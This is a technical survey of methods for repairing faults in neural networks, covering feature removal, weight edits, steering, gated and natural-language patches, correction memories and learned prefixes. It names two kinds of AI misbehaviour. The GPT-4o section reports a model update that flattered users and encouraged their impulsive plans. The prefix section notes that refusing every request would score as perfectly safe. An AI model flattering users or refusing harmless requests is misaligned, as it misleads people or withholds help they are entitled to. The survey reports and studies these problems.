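OmniLearned is a network trained on more than a billion *jets*, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Its smallest version has 3.3 million parameters. One of its tasks is to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from ordinary background jets. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set its threshold to accept 80 per cent of W jets. When they added one photon with a thousandth of the jet's momentum, the network accepted only 54 per cent.

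Physicists require the effect of an added particle to vanish as its energy approaches zero. In a simulated measurement where a quarter of the jets came from W bosons, adding low-energy photons lowered the estimated share to 12 per cent.

The fault came from combining datasets. JetClass contains almost no photons below about 0.85 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of energy), but JetClass-II does contain them. OmniLearned was trained partly to identify which dataset a jet came from, and it learned to treat a low-energy neutral particle as a sign of JetClass-II. One such photon was enough to make it assign a JetClass jet to the wrong dataset, which disrupted its other outputs.

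To find where this happened, the physicists replaced each head's output with its output for the same jet without the photon, much as in causal tracing. Doing this for one head removed 58 per cent of the change in the W score, and doing it for two others removed 19 and 17 per cent. They then trained three autoencoders, one on the inputs to each of these heads, using 2.5 million tokens for each. Each autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at once.

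For the most important head, one feature was active on every added faint neutral particle, but on only 0.8 per cent of the neutral particles normally found in JetClass. With thresholds strict enough to exclude every normal JetClass particle, the three chosen features detected 73 to 89 per cent of the faint ones, while the best single neuron tested detected 62 per cent.

The physicists removed these features from the heads' key weights and compared the result with other repairs. In the table, "remaining response" is how strongly the repaired network responds to added faint particles, as a share of the original network's response. "Response to real changes" is the same ratio for physically meaningful changes, such as wider angles between particles, and should stay at 1. The table shows the worst result from three such changes.

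| Repair of the smallest model | Remaining response | Response to real changes | Parameters counted as changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removed from one head | 0.53 | 0.81 | 511 |
| From two heads | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1,022 |
| From three heads | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| From three heads, half strength | 0.30 | 0.87 | 1,533 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Claude's edits, median of three runs | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |

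After the features were removed from all three heads, the network accepted 78 per cent of W jets with an added photon, up from 54 per cent. Accuracy on unmodified jets fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But the network also became 22 per cent less sensitive to at least one kind of real change, a loss of behavioural fidelity that accuracy did not reveal.

Much of this loss probably occurs because the projection alters the keys of all particles with a component along the removed direction. Most of Claude's edits instead added a detector for faint neutral particles and hid only those it detected, which left the response to real changes almost intact.

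Removing the features only partly kept more of the wanted behaviour but repaired less of the fault. Removal at half strength achieved 79 per cent of the full edit's reduction in the fault and caused 59 per cent of its loss of sensitivity. It also did better on both measures than removing features completely from only one or two heads, so reducing the strength is a better first step towards a milder repair than reducing the number of heads.

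The figure of 1,533 counts only the independent numbers behind the rank-one changes, which can alter all 2,048 weights in each head's key matrix.

One clear advantage of feature removal over fine-tuning was that the repair carried over better to a new task. The physicists trained a new component to estimate a jet's mass from the network's internal activations. With the original network, a faint photon shifted the estimate by 10.6 GeV. The shift fell to 1.1 GeV after feature removal but only to 5.0 GeV after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had corrected the outputs it was trained on more thoroughly than the internal activations that other tasks also use.

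This advantage disappeared in the largest model, which has about 400 million parameters. Its shift was 6.5 GeV after feature removal and 1.8 GeV after fine-tuning. Feature removal left a response to faint particles of 0.58 in the largest model and 0.35 in the medium-sized one, while fine-tuning left 0.05 and 0.03 respectively. The fault was spread over more heads in the larger models, and in the largest no head accounted for more than a quarter of it. A method that relies on finding a few responsible heads may therefore become less useful as models grow, although three models from one family are not much evidence.

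The best repair on these measures was to delete neutral particles below the JetClass thresholds before the jet enters the network, leaving the network itself unchanged. The remaining response was 0.01, and the network kept its full sensitivity to real changes. In this case, an owner who understood the fault well enough to name the feature could also have written the deletion rule.

### Choosing layers and filtering changes

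Lei and colleagues used autoencoders to add an ability to a language model. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 3,865 number theory problems and recorded the resulting weight change, ΔW. Then they tested which parts of ΔW to add to the original model.

For each feature, they divided its average activation on number theory by its average on other subjects. They scored each layer by its highest ratio, and 14 of the 34 layers scored at least 4. Adding 80 per cent of ΔW to those layers raised accuracy on number theory from 29.6 to 39.4 per cent. The best result from adding ΔW to all layers was 30.0 per cent. Editing the selected layers significantly raised accuracy on five of seven mathematical subjects and did not significantly lower it on any.

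Lei and colleagues also filtered ΔW through the features, keeping only the part along directions specific to number theory. This kept between 2 and 3.5 per cent of ΔW's size and gave no significant gain on any subject. The best filtered version scored 33.9 per cent on number theory, and an autoencoder with 16 times as many features did no better. They conclude that autoencoders can show where to edit a model but should not determine the content of the edit.

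The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. By the paper's own statistical test, the difference between 33.9 and 39.4 per cent on 540 problems is not quite significant either, though the differences in algebra and pre-algebra are. The filter may also be flawed. For a feature direction d, the printed formula uses dᵀΔWd, which measures only how far the change ΔW maps d onto itself. If ΔW makes one feature activate another at right angles to it, this quantity is zero. Learning to solve problems presumably requires many such connections, and a filter that kept them might do better.

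The benefit also depends on how the layers are chosen. Editing hand-picked middle layers improved performance in three of the seven subjects, so some of the gain did not require autoencoders. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 reduced the selection to 11 layers and removed nearly all the gain on number theory. Lei and colleagues tested only one model and have not released their code.

The two studies' results are compatible because their tasks differed. The physicists wanted a network to ignore one kind of input, and removing one direction per head was nearly enough. Teaching a network number theory requires new computation, and a list of relevant features does not specify how to connect them.

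### Steering compared with prompting

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could compete with simpler ways of controlling a language model. They gave two Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions and tried to make the answers include one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

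Prompting scored 0.894 on average, LoRA fine-tuning 0.615 and steering with autoencoder features 0.165. Even steering with a difference in averages (activations on texts with the concept minus those on texts without it) scored higher than the autoencoder features, at 0.239. Stronger steering also made the models steadily worse at following instructions, so choosing the strength involved the same kind of compromise as in the physics model.

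This comparison favours prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions. It also tests adding a concept, whereas a repair often has to remove something. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the features' names, which came from an automated system that tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But choosing the features that best detected each concept lowered the score slightly, to 0.157, so a feature that is good at detecting a concept is not necessarily good at producing it.

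Jørgensen and Hansen reply that better names make steering much more effective. They matched features to the subject tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

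However, their method tested only concepts that had a well-matched feature. The owner of a faulty model has to repair its fault whether or not a feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in production.

Another reply is to describe features by their effects as well as their inputs. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model used both descriptions to decide which features were suitable for steering. Steering with the selected features scored 23.2 per cent higher on AxBench concepts than steering without selection, and 30.5 per cent higher than steering with an earlier filter based on output effects alone. The earlier filter must therefore have done slightly worse than no selection. Steering without selection scored only 0.140, so even the improved score is far below the 0.731 that prompting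 scored on the same model in AxBench.

### Does the name predict the effect?

A feature's name usually describes the inputs that activate it, but the effect of editing the feature also depends on how the rest of the network uses it. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) edited image classifiers by scaling each final-layer weight according to how much it relied on a feature. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on other classes, as one would expect from the feature's name.

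The effects of suppressing a "tower" feature were less predictable from its name. The feature was active on both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, but suppressing it mainly reduced accuracy on petrol pumps. Accuracy on churches hardly changed, probably because the network could also recognise them by features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly.

Even the features that seem most important to a model may be accidents of how the autoencoder was trained. Delisle and Tan switched off each feature in turn and measured how much this harmed a language model's predictions. They then looked for the 50 features whose removal did the most harm in a second autoencoder, trained on the same activations from a different random start. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of these 50 features had no close match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features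 chosen at random.

They traced this to the same massive activations that make the copying error look small. An autoencoder can represent the dominant direction with one feature or with several that partly cancel. Suppose the activation is (100, 0). One autoencoder might use the direction (1, 0) at strength 100. Another might use (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 62.5, which add up to the same activation. Switching off the first of these two features leaves (50, −37.5), which has a large second component that the original activation lacked. The resulting damage makes the feature look important, although the feature may not correspond to anything the model uses.

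Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder, and adding it back afterwards, solved most of this problem. In the models where important features had been unusually hard to reproduce, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. Owners who already have an autoencoder can instead exclude features that lie partly along the dominant direction.

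Better selection did not make steering reliable. Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Excluding the misleading features raised success from 0 to 31.9 per cent on one model, but only to 9.0 and 4.2 per cent on two others. On a Gemma 2 model, success was about 64 per cent with or without the correction. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain AxBench's poor results, which also came from Gemma 2.

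Ordinary features vary between autoencoders too. According to Delisle and Tan, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30 per cent of features recurred when they trained autoencoders twice on the same data from Llama 3. Correcting for massive activations made the most important features more reproducible but did not solve this wider problem. A feature that appears in only one run may still support a working repair, but its name is weak evidence of the categories the model itself uses.

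Owners can check for this by training a second autoencoder, as the particle physicists did for their most important head. With at least 2,048 features, both runs found nearly the same direction, and editing the head left a remaining response of 0.53 in one and 0.54 in the other. With the two smallest autoencoders, one of the two runs missed that direction. As the feature's name suggested, removing it made the network less sensitive to faint neutral particles. It also made the network less sensitive to real changes in a jet, which only separate tests revealed.

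## Repairs that leave the weights unchanged

Most patches consist of a *gate*, which determines whether an input is in scope, and a *response*, which supplies a new output if it is. If g(x) is 1 when the gate fires and 0 when it does not, and h(x) is the response, the patched model is

f′(x) = h(x) if g(x) = 1, otherwise f(x)

REASSURE's patches have this structure, with a gate that covers one linear region. Nobody can define the scope so exactly for sentences or photographs, so the gate will make mistakes. It may fire on an out-of-scope input (a *false alarm*) or fail to fire on an in-scope one (a *miss*). Behavioural fidelity depends on the false alarms, because the output is exactly the original model's whenever the gate does not fire. The success of the repair depends on the misses.

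### What a small error rate does

Suppose a service receives 10 million out-of-scope requests a day and the gate has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The patch then wrongly fires on 10,000 of them. If another 1,000 requests are in scope and the gate misses 10 per cent of those, the patch fires on the other 900 and corrects at most that many. Only about one in twelve of the requests it fires on needed correcting, even though the gate is right on 99.9 per cent of out-of-scope requests.

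For false alarms to be rarer than corrections, their rate must be below 900/10,000,000, or 0.009 per cent. By the 3/n rule, an owner needs about 33,000 out-of-scope tests without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident of this. Not every false alarm is a regression, since the original answer may have been wrong or the new response may happen to be right. The false-alarm rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of out-of-scope requests that regress.

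False alarms also add up as an owner installs more patches. If 100 patches each have a gate with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and the gates err independently, 9.5 per cent of out-of-scope requests will trigger at least one gate (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Stricter gates would lower this figure but miss more of the faults.

Some patches, such as a learned prefix or a system instruction, accompany every request. They have no separate gate, so the model's own processing determines whether the answer changes.

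### Patches written in English

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers write patches of the form "if c, then q". In one of their examples, a classifier of restaurant reviews does not know the slang use of "bomb", so the patch reads "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." It should apply to praise for the tacos but not to a report that the police found a bomb in the restaurant.

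Two parts of the network use the patch. The gate reads the input together with c and estimates the probability g that the condition holds. The interpreter reads the input together with q and produces new probabilities I(x, q). The output mixes these with the original ones:

f′(x) = g × I(x, q) + (1 − g) × f(x)

If there are several patches, only the one with the highest g applies. Suppose the original classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and the patch would label it positive. At g = 0.1 the probability falls to 0.81 and the answer stays negative, but it flips once g exceeds 0.44. A slightly mistaken gate therefore shifts the probabilities but leaves most answers unchanged.

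Murty and colleagues trained both parts on synthetic examples made from templates. Some examples contained invented words, such as "wug", whose meaning varied from one example to the next, so the network could get them right only by using the patch. Developers could then add and remove patches without changing any weights. But the owner of a model already in use would have to change its weights once to prepare it, and this can make the model worse. The researchers also tested a network that recognises whether a text describes two people as married, scoring it by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of real couples it finds. The preparation alone lowered F1 from 65.5 to 61.4, and seven patches then raised it to 72.9.

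Patches raised accuracy from 93.1 to 94.5 per cent on reviews that mention stars, and from 89.1 to 93.2 per cent on reviews with slang. Murty and colleagues also measured how many labelled examples fine-tuning needed to match the patches. It needed more than 100 for the couples and the star ratings, but only 16 for the slang. The patched network correctly classified every sentence that used the slang words literally, while the fine-tuned network did much worse on them. The comparison doesn't count the researchers' work in writing the templates and looking through 10 to 20 errors before writing patches for a task.

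The gate often applied a patch whose condition did not hold. Among the predictions about couples that the patches changed, the chosen patch's condition held in only 43 per cent, rising to 72 per cent among the changes that corrected an error. For a patch about widows, the condition held in 11 per cent of all changes. A developer who read the patches would thus have failed to predict more than half of the changes. Used alone, six of the seven patches left F1 below the original score. They worked in combination because the most suitable patch often had the highest g, even when all the values of g were too high.

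Each added patch increases the computation needed at run time, because the gate has to score every patch for every input. Murty and colleagues reported that the largest language models of the time, such as GPT-3, could not reliably use these patches when given them as plain text, but thought that larger models might learn to. In practice, system instructions have succeeded these patches. An operator now writes the rule in ordinary language and relies on the chatbot both to recognise when it applies and to carry it out.

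### Memories of corrections

An external memory stores each correction separately and searches for a match for each request. In SERAC, an early design from 2022, a trained classifier determines whether a stored correction applies and, if so, sends the request to a second model (Singh, 2026, *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*).

Later designs use the language model's own activations to detect a match. GRACE stores the activations that the edited prompt produced at one layer as a *key*, paired with a value that changes the layer's output. It applies the value when new activations lie within a set distance of the key. *WISE* (2024) instead trains a side memory alongside a layer's original weights and uses it when a request produces a high enough activation score. On one set of questions, nearly all unrelated requests scored below 10.

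GRACE's distance rule works poorly when the wording changes. Suppose the stored key is (3, 4). A rewording of the same question produces (6, 8), which has the same direction as the key but twice the length, and an unrelated question produces (4, 3). The rewording is 5 away from the key and the unrelated question only 1.4, so any radius that includes the rewording also includes the unrelated question. Cosine similarity compares direction and ignores length. It is 1 for the rewording and 0.96 for the unrelated question, so a threshold of 0.98 separates them.

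*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) moves a request's activations a small step towards the stored keys they most resemble, then looks for a match by cosine similarity. With 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using cosine similarity raised success on reworded questions from 7 to 33 per cent, and adding the step raised it to 93 per cent. The method takes only one step because repeating it would eventually pull every request towards some stored correction, even an unrelated one.

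Their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 show how the three rules fail. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Edits | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| WISE | 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| HoReN | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
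| HoReN | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GRACE had almost no false alarms but missed nearly every rewording. WISE keeps many edits in the same side memory, where they probably interfere with one another much as edits to the original weights do. Singh found that WISE correctly answered all the edited questions and 86 per cent of the rewordings on Qwen2.5. However, Singh tested each correction separately, so the edits could not interfere with one another.

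HoReN's near-perfect preservation also depended on the unrelated questions being easy to tell apart from the edits. On a benchmark where the unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.68, still far better than the 0.17 to 0.27 scored by AlphaEdit, the null-space method. Fang, Xie and Ran were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

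Singh argues that common benchmarks cannot reveal false alarms. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, Singh tried every action a memory could take, including leaving the model's own answer alone. Leaving the answer alone was never the only right action, because every question asked for an edited fact, so a gate that fired every time would have looked ideal. When Singh removed the matching correction for about half of the questions, leaving the answer alone became the only right action for 52 of them.

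The criticism does not extend to tests on neighbouring subjects, such as those in CounterFact. On these tests, Singh's own memory system, INLAY, preserved only about 83 per cent of the answers. INLAY stores a representation of each question with the words of its answer. When its gate fires, it raises the scores of those words until the model outputs them. Otherwise, the output is bit-for-bit identical to that of the original model. Storing a correction takes 5 to 15 milliseconds, and deleting the entry removes the correction completely.

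INLAY's weakness is that it can apply a correction to a question about the same subject but a different fact. A correction about where the Space Needle stands should not fire when someone asks who designed it. In one test, INLAY wrongly fired 97 per cent of the time, and checking which relation the question concerned lowered this only to 67 per cent. A stricter confidence threshold on another gate didn't help, because that gate's confidence was above 97 per cent even for wrong matches.

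Singh's best results on a test of this kind came from a simpler patch, which retrieved relevant text and added it to the model's prompt. On Qwen2.5, this patch scored 0.44 overall, compared with 0.29 for INLAY. INLAY can only recite a stored answer, whereas a model that reads the correction in its prompt can combine it with other knowledge or ignore it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) applies this approach to questions about images and adds a trained classifier, which checks whether the question is within the scope of the stored correction that a search finds.

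Memories take up more space as they fill. HoReN adds about 4.08 million parameters per 1,000 edits, so 50,000 edits add 204 million, or 2.5 per cent of an 8-billion-parameter model. Beyond about 15,000 edits, it takes more space than WISE's fixed-size memory. *LadderEdit* (2026) stores most corrections in compressed form and keeps only the difficult ones at full size. If N is the number of corrections, K the number kept at full size, and P_r and P_E the compressed and full sizes, then

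memory = N × P_r + K × (P_E − P_r)

Storing 10,000 corrections of 16,000 numbers each takes 160 million numbers of memory. Compressing 9,000 of them to 1,000 numbers each reduces the total to 25 million. When LadderEdit stores a correction, it tests it on held-out rewordings to check whether the compressed version still works.

### A learned prefix

The shortest patch for a language model is a piece of text added to the start of every request. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) replaces this text with numbers found by training. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The patch adds 50 such lists to the start of the input, a total of 204,800 numbers, or 0.003 per cent of the model's size.

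The training needs examples from a second, safer model. It first adjusts the prefix so that the faulty model reproduces the safer model's answers, then uses pairs of answers to make the faulty model favour the safer model's answers over its original ones. Only the prefix changes during training, which took 1.7 hours and produced a 4.7-megabyte file, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

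Arif and colleagues tested three models on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They counted a prompt as toxic if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic. They also tried a plain instruction, "Generate safe responses." Perplexity measures how surprising the output is to another language model, so a rise suggests less fluent text. In a separate evaluation, they used MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects.

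| Model | Toxic prompts: original | With plain instruction | With prefix | Perplexity, original and prefix | MMLU, original and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 8.7, 10.9 | 45.7%, 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 8.0, 14.4 | 66.0%, 65.9% |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 9.1, 12.6 | 49.4%, 44.0% |

The prefix made all three models much less toxic, and the two Llama models kept nearly all of their exam accuracy. Aya lost 5.4 points, and its score in computer security fell from 66 to 52 per cent. These averages do not count regressions, and the prefix is present for every request, so they are a poor measure of how many ordinary answers changed.

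Some of the printed examples suggest that a good deal changed. A second prefix was meant to stop models from assuming a person's gender. Two prompts asked Vicuna, another language model, to continue sentences about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting. With the prefix, it described both friends as "very social and outgoing", in almost the same words, and mentioned neither grey nor collecting. The text scored well because it contained no gendered pronouns.

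A third prefix taught models to refuse harmful requests, and the share of those requests that received an unsafe answer fell from about 70 per cent to zero. But a model that refused everything would also score zero, and Arif and colleagues did not report how often the patched models refused harmless requests. The perplexities they give for the patched and the safer models are identical to four decimal places in all three cases. Separate measurements are unlikely to match so exactly, so these figures are not good evidence that the output stayed fluent.

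Arif and colleagues emphasise that the prefix has about 200 times fewer parameters than a LoRA adapter, but the adapter they chose for this comparison had 40 million. The smallest possible adapter had 2.5 million, only 12 times as many as the prefix, and reduced toxicity by 69 per cent, the same as the prefix. The larger adapter reduced it by 73 per cent. The prefix added 2.5 per cent to the computing time of each use, and the adapters added more than 22 per cent. An owner can eliminate an adapter's added computing time by merging it into the weights, but the repair is then an edit to the weights.

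Prefixes are easy to remove but hard to combine. With a prefix trained against toxicity alone, the model gave toxic responses to 43 per cent of the test prompts. Further training of the same prefix against gender bias raised this to 58 per cent, and adding refusals raised it to 85 per cent. Averaging separately trained prefixes removed nearly all the benefit.

A person cannot tell what a prefix does by reading it. Training started from the numbers for an ordinary sentence about safe responses, which worked much better than starting from random numbers, but it then changed them into lists that need not match any word. The plain instruction had much less effect, so most of the improvement must come from what training added. The prefix meets only the first of the four senses of interpretability, because it is small compared with the model, but its 204,800 numbers are still far too many for a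 person to check.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI repaired the chatbot later that month, first with an instruction and then by returning to an earlier model.

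According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The new instructions left the updated weights in place, along with the update's intended improvements in the use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI writes that the instructions were meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. They required no training, but the model had to process them in every conversation, including those where it had not been flattering anyone. Neither statement gives the instructions' wording, length or measured effect, so outsiders cannot work out how much computation they added or what side effects they had. OpenAI may not have been able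 to measure the effect well, because it had no pre-release tests for sycophancy at the time.

Returning to the earlier model removed the update's fault along with all its useful changes. This added nothing to the running cost, but OpenAI needed a saved copy of the old version and made the switch gradually to keep the service stable. The repair changed far more than the fault when compared with the faulty update, but changed nothing when compared with the model people had used until 24 April. The second comparison seems fairer because few users had had time to adapt to the update, though the choice would have been harder after several months.

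OpenAI did not need to understand the fault to restore the earlier model. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the fault. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI could predict how the restored model would behave because people had already used it, and an explanation of the new weights could hardly have given as good a prediction. But the restored model was not free of sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and the company planned further changes to training and to the system prompt.

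### Predicting what an instruction will do

An instruction such as "Do not flatter the user" is small and states what the owner wants, but its text does not show which answers will change, because that depends on how the model learned in training to respond to instructions. Instructions are still often called the most interpretable repair because anyone can read them.

In one set of deliberately hard controlled tests, Murty and colleagues gave a classifier patches as plain text, without the gate. The classifier produced the intended label in 69 per cent of the cases where a patch applied, and kept its original answer in 64 per cent of the cases where it did not. With the gate and the same patches, both figures were 100 per cent. On real reviews, the plain-text patches left 98 per cent of out-of-scope answers unchanged, but at 10 million out-of-scope requests a day, the remaining 2 per cent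 would be 200,000 changed answers.

The effect also varies between models. Arif and colleagues added a plain safety instruction to three models that had been trained to comply with requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 68 to 28 per cent for Llama 3, but only from 70 to 57 per cent for Mistral. An owner who reuses an instruction on a new model therefore has to test it again. The instruction gave no protection when attackers rephrased their requests to get around the models' defences.

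These were small models, and the classifier dates from 2022. Models with more training in following instructions do better, and prompting was the most effective method in AxBench. An instruction is therefore more likely to work, but the owner still has to test the model to find out what else the instruction affects.

A rule in ordinary code is readable and predictable, but it may fit the fault badly. Murty and colleagues wrote some of their patches as simple text-matching rules. One rule for low star ratings fired on a review by a customer who took off one star for the service but found everything else excellent, which anyone could have predicted from reading the rule. The deletion rule for faint particles worked so well because energy thresholds defined its scope, and code can check those exactly.

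Owners can also use code to decide when a repair applies and let the model write the response. The shop whose chatbot quotes an outdated returns policy could add the new policy only to requests that contain "return" or "refund". All other requests would reach the model unchanged, and the shop would pay for the extra tokens only when it added the policy. But the rule would miss a customer who asks whether she can send her shoes back.

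## Whether the conflict is necessary

Most of the repairs described so far do well on one or two of the three quantities and worse on the rest. The argument that this has to be so rests on four premises:

1. A model's behaviours share weights, so changing one behaviour disturbs others.
2. Protecting the other behaviours takes data, search or proof, all of which cost computation.
3. The repairs that people can understand are only some of the possible repairs, so the best of them cannot beat the best repair overall.
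4. Finding a repair that people can understand costs extra effort.

The conclusion is that no repair can be the easiest to understand, the most faithful and the cheapest all at once.

If protection and understanding always take extra computation, the repair that uses the least computation can never be the best on fidelity or interpretability. But the conflict between interpretability and fidelity depends only on the third premise, where "cannot beat" allows a tie. For the two to conflict, understandable repairs must be strictly worse on fidelity, which is a stronger claim.

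### Conflicts between methods and conflicts in principle

An option is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other option is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one. Suppose four repairs correct the same fault equally well:

| Repair | Side effects a person can predict | Negative flip rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5% | 8 hours |
| B | 60% | 0.1% | 5 hours |
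| C | 40% | 0.6% | 1 hour |
| D | 50% | 0.7% | 6 hours |

Repair D is worse than B on every count, so nobody should choose it. The other three are on the frontier. B is more predictable than D, with fewer regressions and less computing time, so D's weaknesses are not necessary for predictability, though anyone who compared only C and D might conclude that they are.

The frontier includes only the repairs that somebody has thought of. If a new repair had side effects that were 90 per cent predictable, a negative flip rate of 0.1 per cent and a computing time of one hour, it would be the only one left on the frontier, and the conflict would disappear. To show that the conflict is necessary, one has to show that no such repair can exist.

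Methods like D do appear in published comparisons. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made a long sequence of edits to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. SCR is a patch that retrieves stored corrections and adds them to the prompt. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | Edited questions | Rewordings | Unrelated questions | Questions that build on the edit |
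|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

ROME did worse than AlphaEdit on all four tests, and neither adds a running cost. SCR matched or beat every other method in the table, but it makes each later use slower. (Ren and colleagues define the third score as agreement with the original model. The original would then score 100 against itself, so the figures probably count correct answers instead.)

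Ren and colleagues found that none of the methods they timed was fast both to apply and to use afterwards, and they describe a fundamental trade-off between stability and efficiency. Their evidence is a survey of existing methods, so it cannot rule out a better one. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports that when several older editing methods were applied to the latest models, and the models were used as ordinary chatbots, the edits generalised in ways not seen in earlier work. The paper raises the question of whether the usual failures are inherent or come from the way the field set up its experiments.

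The way objectives are written mathematically also makes conflicts look more necessary than they are. Fujitsu's engineers, for example, scored each candidate repair by a weighted sum of corrections and preserved answers. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that people who write objectives as trade-offs tend to assume, wrongly, that the resulting models must also trade one objective off against another.

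### Do shared weights force side effects?

Two kinds of edit avoid side effects by using spare capacity in the network. Claude built the missing jawbone rule from units that had done almost nothing, and null-space projection changes weights only in directions that do not affect how the network processes the protected inputs.

Faults that arise in deployment offer another way out, because there the sharing can help. Li and colleagues, who study vision models moved into new systems, include a fault in which every image arrives as a negative, so that a pixel of brightness x reaches the model as x′ = 1 − x. A first-layer unit was trained to compute wx + b. Since

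w(1 − x′) + b = −wx′ + (w + b)

reversing the sign of the weight and adding w to the bias restores the unit exactly, apart from small errors at the edges of the image. One change to shared weights then restores every behaviour that depends on them. The first premise assumes that the other behaviours were fine before the repair, and here they were not.

The weakness of the first two examples is that they use up the model's spare capacity. An idle unit can take one new rule, and each protected input removes a direction in which the weights can move. How soon this becomes a problem is a mathematical question. The 2023 survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* found no comprehensive theory of editing in new knowledge, though several theorems have appeared since.

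### Theorems on the limits of editing

The core of the matter takes two lines of algebra. Suppose an editor changes a weight matrix W by Δ and wants the key k to return a new value while the keys k₁, …, kₙ return their old ones. If k is a combination of the others, k = a₁k₁ + … + aₙkₙ, then

Δk = a₁Δk₁ + … + aₙΔkₙ

Preserving the other values makes every term on the right zero, so Δk is also zero and the edit has no effect. In the earlier two-dimensional example, (1, 0) equals 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6), so no edit can change the first key's value and preserve the other two. At most d keys with d entries can be linearly independent, so a matrix that stores more than d facts must contain some that an editor cannot change without disturbing others.

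Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, tries to put a number on the disturbance. The theorem concerns a matrix with d rows and d columns that stores n facts, with α = n/d greater than 1. It assumes that the keys are nearly at right angles, so that no two overlap by more than c/√d. If an edit gives one fact exactly its new value v′ in place of v, the values of the other facts shift on average by at least

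(c/√d) × ‖v′ − v‖ × (1 − 1/α)

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Guo uses d = 4,096, c = 1.10 and α = 2.1, which puts the average shift at 0.9 per cent of the edit's size. Adding up the shifts gives a limit on the number of edits:

K = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

Here η is the average size of an edit, and τ is the largest total shift the owner will tolerate. With η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 13 edits.

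These results are weaker than they look. The stated assumption limits how much keys overlap but does not require any overlap. If the edited key is at right angles to every other key, the edit disturbs nothing, however large α is. The proof avoids this case by treating the keys as random. The limit of 13 also assumes that the shifts all point the same way, but the proof treats successive edits as independent, so the shifts would partly cancel. The proof's own variance formula gives a limit of about 85.

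The measurements give mixed support for the theory. Llama 2 kept 90.8 per cent of 5,000 unrelated facts after 10 ROME edits and 84.1 per cent after 15. This is close to the prediction, but Guo had set τ by looking at when such losses became measurable. For MEMIT, which spreads its edits over three layers, the theory allows about 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 90.4 per cent after 15 and 83.7 per cent after 25.

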